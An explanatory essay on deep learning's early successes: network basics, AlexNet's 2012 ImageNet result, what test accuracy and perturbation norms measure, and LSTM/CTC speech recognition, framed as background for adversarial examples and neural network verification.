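# From the 2012 ImageNet result and end-to-end speech recognition to adversarial examples and neural network verification

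## How does a neural network classify an image or a sound, and how is it tested?

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, which a computer sets by working through examples. Between 2012 and 2014, networks with many layers, called deep neural networks, became the leading method for two long-standing problems: naming the object in a photograph and turning recorded speech into text. In late 2013, researchers reported that they could make the same kind of network misclassify a photograph by changing it so slightly that a person sees no difference. Inputs altered in this way are called adversarial examples. Some researchers then turned from testing networks to proving things about them, which is called neural network verification. Papers in that field still tend to open with these events as the reason the field exists. Whether the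 events explain the field depends on what the early successes measured and what a proof would add, and answering either question requires knowing how a network turns an input into an answer.

### From pixels to probabilities

A network takes in a list of numbers and gives out another list. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, uses the example of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels, and each pixel is a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white), so the image enters the network as 784 numbers. For sound, engineers cut the recording into short slices called frames and describe each frame by a set of coefficients. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, describe networks that take in several frames at once and give out a probability for each of thousands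 of fragments of speech sounds.

Between input and output stand the layers, and each layer consists of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and adds one more number of its own, the bias. It then applies a non-linear function to the sum. The usual choice is ReLU, defined as ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. If x is the list of numbers coming in, W the table of all the layer's weights and b the list of its biases, the whole layer is

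ReLU(Wx + b).

In *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification*, Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz (2022) write a complete network as this step repeated, with each layer's output as the next layer's input.

A very small network from *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019) shows the arithmetic. Its task is "exclusive or": given two inputs that are each 0 or 1, answer yes if exactly one of them is 1. The first layer has two neurons. Both add the two inputs together, and the second also subtracts 1. For the input (0, 0) the sums are (0, −1), which ReLU turns into (0, 0). The last layer has no ReLU and produces two scores, one for "no" and one for "yes". Call the two numbers from the first layer h₁ and h₂. Weights that do the job are

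no = 1 − h₁ + 2h₂ and yes = h₁ − 2h₂.

The input (0, 0) then scores (1, 0), so the answer is no. The input (1, 0) gives h = (1, 0) and scores (0, 1), so the answer is yes. The input (1, 1) gives h = (2, 1) and scores (1, 0), so the answer is no. Without the ReLU, the task is impossible, because two layers of weighted sums collapse into a single weighted sum. If that sum rises when either input goes from 0 to 1, it must rise further when both do. With enough neurons, a network of this kind can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. This result is called the universal approximation theorem.

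In a convolutional network, the early layers slide small learned filters over the image, so the same few weights apply to every patch. This is still a weighted sum plus a bias, as *Optimization and Abstraction* notes, so ReLU(Wx + b) still describes it. A recurrent network reads a sequence step by step and carries a hidden state forward. Albarghouthi points out that when the input's length is known, one can unroll the network into an ordinary one without loops.

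The last layer of a classifier gives one score per possible label, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. If zᵢ is the score of label i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ),

where the sum runs over all labels. The scores (1, 0) from the little network become about 0.73 for "no" and 0.27 for "yes". The network's answer is the label with the largest probability. These numbers add up to one for every input whatever, including a square of random noise, so a high probability is no sign that the input resembles anything in the examples.

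### Training, and the same gradient turned on the input

A real network learns its weights from examples with known labels. Training starts from random weights and uses a loss, which measures how bad each prediction is. With softmax outputs the natural choice, according to Hinton and colleagues, is the cross-entropy. For a single correct label, this is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that label. In the example above, the loss is 0.31 if the right answer was "no" and 1.31 if it was "yes". The cross-entropy changes smoothly as the weights change, whereas the number of mistakes, as Albarghouthi explains, changes in jumps and so gives no slope to follow.

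The slope is the gradient: a list that states, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss,

new weights = old weights − η × gradient,

where η is the step size. In practice programmers compute the gradient on a small random batch of examples, take a step, and repeat with another batch many times over. An algorithm called backpropagation supplies the whole gradient in a single sweep from the output back to the first layer.

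Learning every layer in this way broke with earlier practice. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account of a yearly contest in classifying photographs, reports that the winners of 2010 and 2011 used hand-designed image features and trained only a relatively simple classifier on them. Most earlier speech recognition systems used hidden Markov models, which describe how an utterance passes from one sound to the next, and Gaussian mixtures, which score how well a slice of audio fits each sound.

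Backpropagation can compute the gradient of a network's output with respect to its input as well as its weights. With the weights fixed, this gradient measures how fast the output would change if a given pixel's value increased slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced saliency maps, which are made from the gradient of a label's score with respect to the input image and take one backward pass to compute. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes the map as brightest at the pixels where a small change would most alter the prediction. The gradient therefore helps show what a network relies on, and also how someone could alter the image to change the answer. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) compares the use of gradients in training and in attacks. Training looks for weights θ that make loss(θ, x, y) small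 on an input x with label y, while an attack fixes θ and looks for a small change δ that makes loss(θ, x + δ, y) large.

### What a test measures

A network with millions of weights can overfit, which means it learns accidental patterns in its training examples that hold nowhere else. A low loss on those examples therefore proves little. Researchers train the network on some of the labelled examples, the training set, and keep the rest, the test set, for testing. Lecturers at the University of British Columbia (UBC) teach as the golden rule of the subject that test data must not influence training in any way.

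A test result is an average. In the ImageNet contest, an algorithm could give five labels for each image, and it made a mistake only if the correct label was not among them. Its top-5 error was the fraction of test images on which it made a mistake. The network that won in 2012 had a top-5 error of 15.3% in its best entry, so its five labels included the correct one for about 85% of the test images.

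Accuracy on test images can be used to estimate a network's accuracy on all images from the same source. If a network classifies 85% of 10,000 images correctly, and those images were drawn independently at random, then by ordinary sampling theory its accuracy over the whole source is within about 0.7 percentage points of 85%, with 95% confidence. This estimate doesn't require any knowledge of how the network works inside, which is much of the appeal of testing. It applies to future inputs only if they come from the same distribution as the test inputs, meaning that the same process determines which inputs appear and how often.

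Some assumption about how later data will relate to the training data is unavoidable. If an adversary could flip every label after training (the example in the UBC lecture), nothing learned would be useful. But the assumption that both come from the same distribution is easy to break, even by accident. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), researchers built new test sets for two image collections, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and accuracy dropped significantly on both. The more recent models lost the least accuracy, which suggests that the drop did not come from years of tuning models to the old test images. Slight differences in how the new images were gathered seem a better explanation. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so a test score is probably more reliable for comparing two networks than for predicting how often either will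 fail in use. Mądry and Kolter make the general point in *Adversarial Robustness* that people use machine learning on different distributions from the ones they trained it on.

### Near one input, and everywhere near it

An adversary deliberately chooses inputs, which violates the assumption that they are drawn at random. Analyzing this precisely requires a measure of how far a changed image is from the original. The pixel-by-pixel change is called the perturbation, and its size is measured by a norm. Most papers use one of two norms. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any one pixel.

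Brightening every pixel of the three-pixel image (0.5, 0.2, 0.7) by 0.2 gives (0.7, 0.4, 0.9). This perturbation, (0.2, 0.2, 0.2), has an L-infinity norm of 0.2 and an L2 norm of √0.12, about 0.35. Brightening only the first pixel of the original image by 0.3 gives (0.8, 0.2, 0.7), and both norms of this perturbation, (0.3, 0, 0), are 0.3. The first perturbation is therefore smaller than the second in L-infinity norm but larger in L2 norm.

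The gap widens with the number of pixels. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.1 gives an L-infinity norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 2.8. Turning a single black pixel white gives a norm of 1 on both measures. But as Albarghouthi observes, an L-infinity limit of 1 allows the all-black and the all-white image, neither of which is a digit, while an L2 limit of 1 allows a large change to only a few pixels. Neither norm matches human judgement well. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees can produce a large perturbation in both norms, though a person would barely notice the change. Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, defend small norm limits on the grounds that people agree the label should stay the same within a small enough distance, though the true region of agreement is surely larger and less regular.

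With a norm in hand, one can put two claims about a network next to each other:

- It is right on 85% of inputs sampled from a certain source.
- It is right on every input within a distance ε of this particular image.

The first claim is about the average case, and the second, an informal version of what specialists call local robustness, is about the worst case. Mądry and colleagues express this difference in terms of the loss. Ordinary training minimises the expected loss over the data distribution, an objective that does not include perturbations. A worst-case version would minimise the expectation of the largest loss that any permitted perturbation can cause.

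A network can be accurate on test images without being right on every input near them, and vice versa. The altered images around a photograph may be so rare among natural photographs that a network could be wrong on some of them near every test image without measurably lowering its 85% accuracy. Conversely, a network that answers "cat" to everything is right on every input near any picture of a cat, but wrong on every picture of anything else.

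Could one simply test the second claim too, by trying many images near the first? A single failure refutes the claim. Any number of successes leaves it open, and a small construction shows why. Let t be the amount by which one brightens an image, and suppose a tester has tried t = 0 and t = 0.01 and found the right answer both times. Consider the function

ReLU(t − 0.004) − 2 ReLU(t − 0.005) + ReLU(t − 0.006).

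This function is zero everywhere except between 0.004 and 0.006, where it forms a tiny spike. Multiplying it by a large enough number and adding it to the score of a wrong label produces a second network that agrees with the first on both tests but gives the wrong answer at t = 0.005. More tests would narrow the gaps between them, but a narrower spike would still fit. The universal approximation theorem implies that networks can fit nearly any function, including functions that give wrong answers nearly anywhere.

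A greyscale file usually stores each pixel as one of 256 levels, so the number of images near a given one is finite, but it is too large for a tester to try them all in practice. If each of 784 pixels can either stay the same or move by one level, there are already 2⁷⁸⁴ images, roughly 10²³⁶.

Random sampling near the image is a slightly better test because it gives a statistical bound. If the network still classifies the image correctly under 10,000 random perturbations, then with 95% confidence, a perturbation drawn the same way has less than about a 0.03% chance of causing an error. This is reassuring about random noise, but much less so about an attacker, who needs only one failure and can follow the gradient to find it. Goodfellow and Papernot point out that finding n inputs that fail gives a lower bound on how many exist, but security requires an upper bound.

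A trained network may well contain no spikes like the one above. A tester who knew a limit on how fast the scores can change could draw a conclusion about all the inputs between the tested ones. That limit has to come from the weights rather than the test results, because the two networks in the example give the same outputs on every tested input and differ only in their weights.

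## What did the 2012 ImageNet network do, and why did it win?

In the autumn of 2012, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, two graduate students at the University of Toronto, and their adviser Geoffrey Hinton entered a convolutional network in the ImageNet contest. Its top-5 error was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. They competed under the name SuperVision, and the network later became known as AlexNet, after Krizhevsky. Other researchers had already used most of its components on smaller images. The amount of data and computation behind the network seems to explain its margin better than any single component does.

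### A contest with a thousand labels

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li, now a professor at Stanford, began planning in 2006. She aimed to cover every noun in English. Its categories come from WordNet, a database of words and their relationships. For each category, Li's group queried several image search engines with synonyms and translations into other languages. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to vote on whether each photograph matched the category. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* reports that the contest's organisers checked 1,500 test images by hand and found only five wrong labels.

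The contest started in 2010 and uses 1,000 of the categories. In 2012 there were 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images for tuning, and 100,000 test images. (The AlexNet paper gives 150,000 test images, which was the size of the 2010 test set.) Entrants received the training images in June and the test images in July, according to the contest calendar (ImageNet, 2012). The organisers withheld the test labels. They had gathered the validation and test images together and split them at random, so these two sets meet the same-distribution assumption about as well as real photographs can.

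Each image has one label, even if it shows several things. A photograph labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and an algorithm cannot determine which one the label refers to, so the organisers scored entries by top-5 error. Some categories are also very similar, since 120 of the 1,000 are dog breeds.

The winners of 2010 and 2011 had top-5 errors of 28.2% and 25.8%, and the 2012 runner-up, a University of Tokyo team called ISI, had 26.2%. The categories changed a little from year to year, so these figures are not strictly comparable, but progress with hand-designed features had clearly slowed. According to ImageNet's results page, ISI computed several kinds of hand-designed descriptor for each image, condensed each kind into a long list of numbers, trained a linear classifier on each list, and added up the classifiers' weighted scores.

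### Eight layers

AlexNet took pixel values as its input. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton shrank each photograph until its shorter side was 256 pixels long, cut out the central square, and subtracted each pixel's average value over the training set. Each input was a 224 × 224 pixel patch of this square, with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers in all.

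The first layer has 96 filters. Each covers 11 × 11 pixels in three colours, so it has 363 weights. It moves across the image four pixels at a time and computes one weighted sum at each position, to which the network applies ReLU. After training, most of these filters responded to edges and stripes at various angles, and others to blobs of colour. Four more convolutional layers each apply filters to the previous layer's output. The last three layers are fully connected, so each of their neurons takes every output of the previous layer as input. The final layer has 1,000 neurons, whose scores go into softmax.

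| Layer | Filters, or inputs to each neuron | Neurons | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, convolutional | 96 filters of 11 × 11 × 3 | 290,400 | 35,000 |
| 2, convolutional | 256 filters of 5 × 5 × 48 | 186,624 | 307,000 |
| 3, convolutional | 384 filters of 3 × 3 × 256 | 64,896 | 885,000 |
| 4, convolutional | 384 filters of 3 × 3 × 192 | 64,896 | 664,000 |
| 5, convolutional | 256 filters of 3 × 3 × 192 | 43,264 | 442,000 |
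| 6, fully connected | 9,216 inputs | 4,096 | 37.7 million |
| 7, fully connected | 4,096 inputs | 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| 8, fully connected | 4,096 inputs | 1,000 | 4.1 million |

The weight counts follow from the filter sizes and add up to about 61 million, which *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* rounds to 60 million. The paper also reports 650,000 neurons. The original version listed 253,440 neurons in the first layer, which the 2017 reprint corrects to 290,400 (55 × 55 × 96). But filters 11 pixels wide that move in steps of four still don't fit evenly across a 224-pixel input; they need 227 pixels, which gives exactly 55 positions.

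Sharing weights greatly reduces how many the network needs. If each of the 290,400 neurons in the first layer had its own 363 weights, that layer alone would need 105 million. With sharing, the five convolutional layers together hold less than 4% of the network's weights, yet removing any one of the middle layers lowered top-1 accuracy (the share of images whose single most probable label is correct) by about 2 percentage points. Krizhevsky and his co-authors concluded that depth mattered. They also wrote that no convolutional layer holds more than 1% of the weights. The third holds about 1.5%, but this small error doesn't affect their argument.

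Two further operations sit between some of the layers. Max-pooling shrinks a layer's output by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. AlexNet uses neighbourhoods of 3 × 3 whose centres are two positions apart, so they overlap, and it does this after the first, second and fifth layers. Response normalisation follows the first two layers, before the pooling. It divides a neuron's output a by a quantity that grows with the outputs of neighbouring filters at the same position:

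b = a / (2 + 0.0001 × S)^0.75,

where S is the sum of the squared outputs of five adjacent filters, including the neuron's own. The divisor is about 1.7 when S is close to zero and about 2.3 when S is 10,000. A strong response from one filter therefore damps its neighbours a little.

Graphics processing units (GPUs) suit neural networks because they can carry out many multiplications at once, but the network was too big for a single graphics card of the time. The Nvidia GTX 580 had only 3 gigabytes of memory, so Krizhevsky split the filters evenly between two cards and let the cards exchange data only at certain layers. The 48 appears in the table because filters in the second layer read only the 48 first-layer outputs on their own card. In every run, training produced mostly colour-independent filters on one card and mostly colour-specific filters on the other.

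Training went through the 1.2 million images about 90 times in batches of 128, which comes to more than 800,000 steps and took five to six days. The steps modify the plain rule for gradient descent. With w for a weight, η for the step size and v for a running velocity, each step computes

new v = 0.9 v − 0.0005 η w − η × gradient, and then new w = w + new v.

The first term keeps the weights moving in the direction of recent steps, and the second pulls every weight slightly towards zero. Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, adds that the computer was in Krizhevsky's bedroom at his parents' house, and that he spent a year adjusting and retraining the network.

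### Keeping the network from memorising

Choosing one label out of 1,000 takes about ten bits of information, so the training labels provide about 12 million bits to determine 60 million weights. A network with so little label information per weight can easily overfit. Krizhevsky and his co-authors used two main methods to reduce overfitting.

They enlarged the training set with altered copies of the images, a technique called data augmentation. Each time the program used a photograph in training, it cut a random 224 × 224 patch out of the 256 × 256 square and sometimes mirrored it. By the paper's count, this multiplies the training set by 2,048 (32 × 32 × 2), though the copies closely resemble each other. The program also shifted the colours, using the three main directions in which pixel colours vary across ImageNet. For each image, it drew three random numbers, one per direction, and added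 the resulting shift to every pixel. This imitates a change in the brightness and colour of the light. For testing, the network classified ten fixed patches of each image (the four corners and the centre, plus their mirror images) and averaged the ten sets of probabilities.

The other defence against overfitting was dropout, which Hinton's group had introduced that same year. During training, the program sets the output of each neuron in the first two fully connected layers to zero with probability one half, choosing afresh for every image. This keeps a neuron from depending on any particular other neuron, which may be missing for the next image. Dropout is also a way to average many networks with little computation. The two layers have 8,192 neurons, so there are 2⁸¹⁹² possible thinned networks, all sharing the same weights. At test time, every neuron is active and the program halves their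 outputs, which approximates an average over all the thinned networks. Dropout roughly doubles the number of training steps needed.

### What each choice gained

Krizhevsky and colleagues ran most of their experiments on the 2010 contest data, because the organisers had released the test labels for that year only. On that test set AlexNet had a top-1 error of 37.5% and a top-5 error of 17.0%. The best results that anyone had published before were 45.7% and 25.7%. (An abstract in the online proceedings gives 39.7% and 18.9% for AlexNet, along with a smaller number of neurons, and apparently describes an earlier version.) The paper credits several design choices with part of the improvement, in percentage points of error:

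| Design choice | Top-1 gain | Top-5 gain |
|---|---|---|
| Larger network on two GPUs, compared with half as many filters on one | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Response normalisation | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Overlapping pooling | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Random colour shifts in training | over 1 | not given |
| Averaging over ten patches in testing | 1.5 | 1.3 |

The gain from two GPUs comes from using a larger network. The comparison may underestimate that gain, because the smaller network kept its full number of filters in the last convolutional layer. Halving them would have shrunk the fully connected layers too. The 0.3-point gain from overlapping pooling is less certain, because the paper doesn't report how much results varied over repeated runs, and identical networks that start from different random weights can end up with different errors. In *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, Cireşan,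 Meier and colleagues (2011) trained one design 100 times on a small collection of toy photographs and got errors from 1.72% to 3.69%. They considered that collection unusually erratic, but the range shows why a single pair of runs cannot reliably establish a small difference.

None of these refinements explains the win. If someone removed the response normalisation, the overlapping pooling, half the filters and the ten-patch averaging, and the losses simply added up, the top-5 error would rise from 17.0% to 21.0%, still almost five points better than the earlier record. Random patches, dropout and ReLU probably mattered more, but their effects on the error are harder to quantify. The network overfitted substantially without random patches or without dropout, but the paper gives no error rate for either case. ReLU made training faster. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten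 classes, a four-layer network with ReLU reached a training error of 25% six times faster than one with tanh, the S-shaped function that was then standard. The paper ranks ReLU first among its architectural choices because experiments with such large networks would otherwise have taken too long.

The authors also did not train AlexNet on a fraction of ImageNet to measure how much its accuracy depended on the number of images. Their closest test used a network with one extra convolutional layer, which they first trained on the entire autumn 2011 ImageNet release of 15 million images in 22,000 categories. Its top-5 error on the 2012 validation images was 16.6%, compared with 18.2% for the ordinary network. Some of that gain may come from the extra layer.

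### The margin in 2012

AlexNet's 15.3% top-5 error came from averaging seven networks, two of which were first trained on the larger ImageNet release. A single network of the standard design had an error of 18.2%, and an average of five had 16.4%. Averaging did not give AlexNet an unfair advantage, since ISI also combined several classifiers. The extra images might have, but the five-network entry, which ImageNet lists separately as using only the supplied training data, also beat ISI by almost ten points. Of the full 10.9-point gap, a single network accounts for 8.0 points, averaging five networks for another 1.8, and adding the two networks with extra training for the last 1.1.

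The gap is too large to be explained by luck in the choice of test images. The organisers estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test images and rescoring each entry. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* gives 99.9% confidence intervals of 16.0% to 16.8% for the five networks and 25.7% to 26.7% for ISI. AlexNet also did better than ISI on nearly all categories in ImageNet's own analysis of the contest. Still, with only one guess per image, the seven networks together were wrong on 36.7% of the validation images.

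### How new was it?

Convolutional networks go back to the Neocognitron, which Kunihiko Fukushima published in 1980. Around 1990, Yann LeCun and colleagues trained such networks with backpropagation to read handwritten digits. Their later design, LeNet, has essentially the structure of a small AlexNet. By 2011, Dan Cireşan, Jürgen Schmidhuber and colleagues in Switzerland were training deep convolutional networks on GPUs, including the GTX 580, the same model used for AlexNet. They said the biggest difference from LeCun's design was max-pooling. They also showed that ordinary backpropagation could train a network with seven hidden layers, which many researchers had thought impractical.

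Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012) published the group's next report, *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, in February, months before the ImageNet contest. They averaged the predictions of several networks and trained them on randomly shifted, scaled and rotated images. Their error rate on a standard set of German traffic signs was 0.54%, about half that of human volunteers. On handwritten Chinese, with 3,755 different characters, it was 6.5%, compared with 10.0% for the best earlier method. Networks from this group won four image recognition contests in 2011 and 2012. Krizhevsky and his co-authors cite both reports and call their own two-GPU arrangement somewhat similar to the columns of Cireşan's network.

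Hsu, a historian at the Computer History Museum, argues that these earlier wins were on smaller datasets and did not change the field, and that AlexNet was the first to combine deep networks, large datasets and GPUs. This claim is too strong, because the Chinese character training set had 938,679 images, not far short of ImageNet's 1.2 million, and nearly four times as many classes. But each of those images was a greyscale square of 48 × 48 pixels, or 2,304 numbers, with one character in the middle. AlexNet's inputs were photographs of cluttered scenes, with 65 times as many numbers per image. AlexNet also had ReLU and dropout, which the Swiss networks lacked. Its main novelty was making a known kind of network work on ordinary photographs, at a scale where it competed directly with the established methods of computer vision.

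### How people received it

Krizhevsky presented the result in October 2012 at a workshop during a computer vision conference in Florence. According to Hsu, veteran researchers there were unconvinced, while LeCun called it a turning point. In the prologue to the 2017 reprint, Krizhevsky and his co-authors write that, around the time of their win, the field's leading conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that a neural network could give no insight into how to design a vision system. Most researchers then believed that such a system needed careful design by hand.

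This account comes from the winners, but the contest's records support its main point. The vast majority of entries used deep convolutional networks in 2013, and almost all did in 2014. The best top-5 error without extra training data fell to 11.7% in 2013 and 6.7% in 2014. In their epilogue, the authors give much of the credit to the people who had developed convolutional networks over many years, and call Li's dataset the essential missing ingredient.

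The paper came with public code for training convolutional networks on GPUs. In March 2025, the Computer History Museum and Google released the 2012 source code of AlexNet itself. Many of the programs called "AlexNet" already online were reconstructions from the paper. Hsu had first asked Krizhevsky about the original code in 2020. Google owned it, having bought the three researchers' company, and it took five years to negotiate the release and identify the right version among many. When the code was released, the paper had more than 172,000 citations. Hsu describes the network as the start of today's prevailing approach to artificial intelligence.

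### What "robust" meant in 2012

The AlexNet paper calls the features that dropout produces "robust", meaning that they remain useful when a random half of the other neurons in their layer are turned off, which happens only during training. Cireşan and colleagues called their networks robust because the error hardly changed when they started training from different random weights. Neither use of the word refers to how a network performs when someone alters the image.

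Data augmentation was meant to make the network give the same answer when an object moves a little or the light changes. A network has to learn this stability, at least in part. In their 2011 experiments on toy photographs, Cireşan and colleagues reduced the error from 7.86% to 4.71% by shifting the training images by up to 5%, and they noted that this contradicts the common belief that convolutional networks are insensitive to shifts. AlexNet did not become fully insensitive either. Averaging its probabilities over ten patches of each image lowered the top-5 error by 1.3 points, which could not have happened if the probabilities had been the same for every patch.

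These alterations were of very few kinds, and all were random or fixed in advance. A colour shift, for example, adds the same three numbers to every pixel. Someone who wants the network to fail can change each of the 150,528 input values separately and choose the changes by their effect. The paper does not test the network against such changes.

The network's last layer before the scores turns every image into 4,096 numbers. For several test images, Krizhevsky and colleagues looked up the training images whose numbers were nearest in Euclidean distance. They found other elephants for an elephant and other dogs for a dog, in a variety of poses, although the pixels of these pictures were generally far apart by the same measure. The network had learned to place very different images of the same thing close together. The paper did not test whether it might also place two nearly identical images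 far apart. Within about a year, a group that included Sutskever had found such pairs for AlexNet.

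## How did recurrent networks learn to transcribe speech end to end?

Deep networks were used in speech recognition before they won the ImageNet contest. From 2009 on, researchers put feedforward networks, which process each input without memory of earlier ones, inside recognisers based on hidden Markov models. These hybrids produced the large drop in error rates that several laboratories confirmed. Between 2013 and 2015, recurrent networks learned to turn audio into text without hidden Markov models. This end-to-end training, in which one network learns the whole path from audio to text, mainly made recognisers simpler, and it needed far more recorded speech to compete with the hybrids.

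### Networks inside hidden Markov systems

A hidden Markov model treats an utterance as a sequence of states, typically three for each speech sound. Because a sound changes with its neighbours, the model has separate states for the same sound in different surroundings, and thousands remain even after engineers merge similar ones. To transcribe a recording, the system searches for the words whose states best explain the frames, based on how well each frame fits each state, how probable each step between states is, and how probable the words are as English. The word probabilities come from a language model, which learns from text alone. A trigram model, for example, estimates the probability of each word from the two words before it.

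In a hybrid system, a neural network replaces the Gaussian mixtures that scored the fit between frames and states. It takes in a frame with its neighbours (often 11 frames in all) and outputs a probability for every state. The Markov model needs the reverse, the probability of the frames given the state. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

p(frames | state) = p(state | frames) × p(frames) / p(state).

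The factor p(frames) is the same for every state, so the system can ignore it and divide the network's output for each state by that state's share of all frames. Suppose the network gives 0.3 to a silence state that accounts for 20% of frames, and 0.1 to a state that accounts for 0.1% of frames. The scores are 1.5 and 100, so the rare state fits the frames far better.

Training such a network requires a state label for every frame, and nobody writes these by hand. Hinton and colleagues produced them with an existing Gaussian system, which uses the correct transcript to find the most probable match between frames and states, a step called forced alignment. The network learned better when the system that produced its labels was better at recognising speech.

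Speech recognition is usually measured by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. The best-known hybrid results are for Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations. The table gives word error rates in per cent on two test sets. A hidden layer is any layer between the input and the output.

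| What scores the frames | Hub5'00, Switchboard part | RT03S, Fisher part |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures, 309 hours of training speech | 23.6 | 27.4 |
| Network with one hidden layer, one frame at a time | 26.0 | 29.4 |
| The same, with five neighbouring frames on each side | 22.4 | 25.7 |
| Network with seven hidden layers | 17.1 | 19.6 |
| The same, with a new forced alignment | 16.4 | 18.6 |
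| The same, with many weights set to zero | 16.1 | 18.5 |
| Gaussian mixtures, 2,000 hours, several passes | 17.1 | 18.6 |

A shallow network that saw one frame at a time did worse than the Gaussian mixtures. Giving it neighbouring frames as well lowered the error by almost 4 points, and adding more layers lowered it by another 5 or 6. The final network did at least as well as a Gaussian system trained on more than six times as much speech. Hinton and colleagues also credit predicting thousands of context-dependent states instead of a few plain sounds. Initial training without labels, which had attracted much attention, improved the Switchboard result by less than a point.

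Their article presents "the shared views of four research groups", at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM, and is persuasive largely because the groups agree. The gains varied considerably between tasks. On Google's voice search and dictation, the error rate fell from 16.0% to 12.3%, although the Gaussian system had been trained on more speech. It fell from 52.3% to 47.6% on YouTube videos, and from 18.8% to 17.5% on IBM's broadcast news task. The largest reduction among the article's five tasks was on Switchboard, where the error rate fell by about a third.

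### Memory from frame to frame

At the usual rate of one frame every 10 milliseconds, 11 frames cover about a tenth of a second. A recurrent network has no such fixed window. At frame t it combines the new input x with its own hidden state h from the previous frame:

hₜ = f(Wxₜ + Uhₜ₋₁ + b),

where W, U and b stay the same for all frames and f is a non-linear function. In principle, the state can carry information from the start of an utterance to its end.

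In practice, simple recurrent networks often lose information about earlier inputs. For example, a single neuron with W = 1, U = 0.5, b = 0 and ReLU as f, given the inputs 1, 0, 0, has the states 1, 0.5 and 0.25. After 20 frames of zeros, less than a millionth of the original state is left. With U = 2, the state would grow to more than a million. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the same factors at each frame, so the gradient also fades or explodes, and the network has trouble learning to connect a sound with something that came half a second earlier.

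LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, adds a memory cell c and three gates. The gates i, f and o (here f is a gate and no longer a function) are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current input and the previous hidden state. They act on the cell as follows:

cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜ tanh(Wxₜ + Uhₜ₋₁ + b), and then hₜ = oₜ tanh(cₜ).

The forget gate f controls how much of the old memory stays, the input gate i controls how much new information enters, and the output gate o controls how much of the cell's value passes to the rest of the network. If f is 1 and i is 0, the cell keeps its value exactly. With f at 0.99, over a third of the value remains after 100 frames, or one second, while with f at 0.5, less than 10⁻³⁰ of it would remain. *Speech Recognition with Deep Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, Mohamed and Hinton, 2013) used a variant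 in which the gates also take the cell's own value as input.

Identifying a sound can require knowing what comes after it as well as what came before. A bidirectional network therefore has two parallel recurrent layers, one reading the utterance forwards and the other backwards, and passes both sets of states to the next layer. The network can't finish until the speaker stops, which is acceptable for recordings but awkward for live dictation.

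### CTC: adding up the alignments

A recurrent network's memory does not by itself remove the need for forced alignment. *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) reports 14.1 characters per second in its English recordings, compared with about 100 frames per second. A transcript gives the characters in order but not the frames in which they occur, so a loss that compares output and label frame by frame cannot be computed from the transcript alone.

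In 2006, Alex Graves, Schmidhuber and two colleagues published connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a loss that works from the transcript alone. CTC adds a blank symbol to the alphabet to represent no output. At each frame, softmax gives a probability to every letter and to the blank. A path chooses one symbol per frame, and its probability is the product of the chosen symbols' probabilities. Merging repeated symbols and then deleting the blanks turns a path into text, so the path c, c, blank, a, t, t spells "cat". The blank also makes double letters possible, because l, l merges into a single "l" while l, blank, l gives "ll".

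The smallest useful example has two frames and only the symbols "a" and blank. If the network gives "a" a probability of 0.6 in the first frame and 0.5 in the second, the blank gets 0.4 and 0.5.

| Path | Probability | Transcript |
|---|---|---|
| a, a | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | a |
| a, blank | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | a |
| blank, a | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | a |
| blank, blank | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | (empty) |

Three paths spell "a", so its probability is 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.8. If "a" is the correct transcript, the CTC loss is −ln(0.8) ≈ 0.22.

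If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of "a" in the two frames, the sum equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Raising p₁ by 0.1 would add 0.05 to it, and raising p₂ by 0.1 would add 0.04. Gradient descent therefore raises the probability of "a" in both frames, without anyone having to specify which frame contains the sound. Once one frame gives "a" a probability near 1, raising the other frame's probability adds almost nothing to the sum, so that frame can output a blank with little effect.

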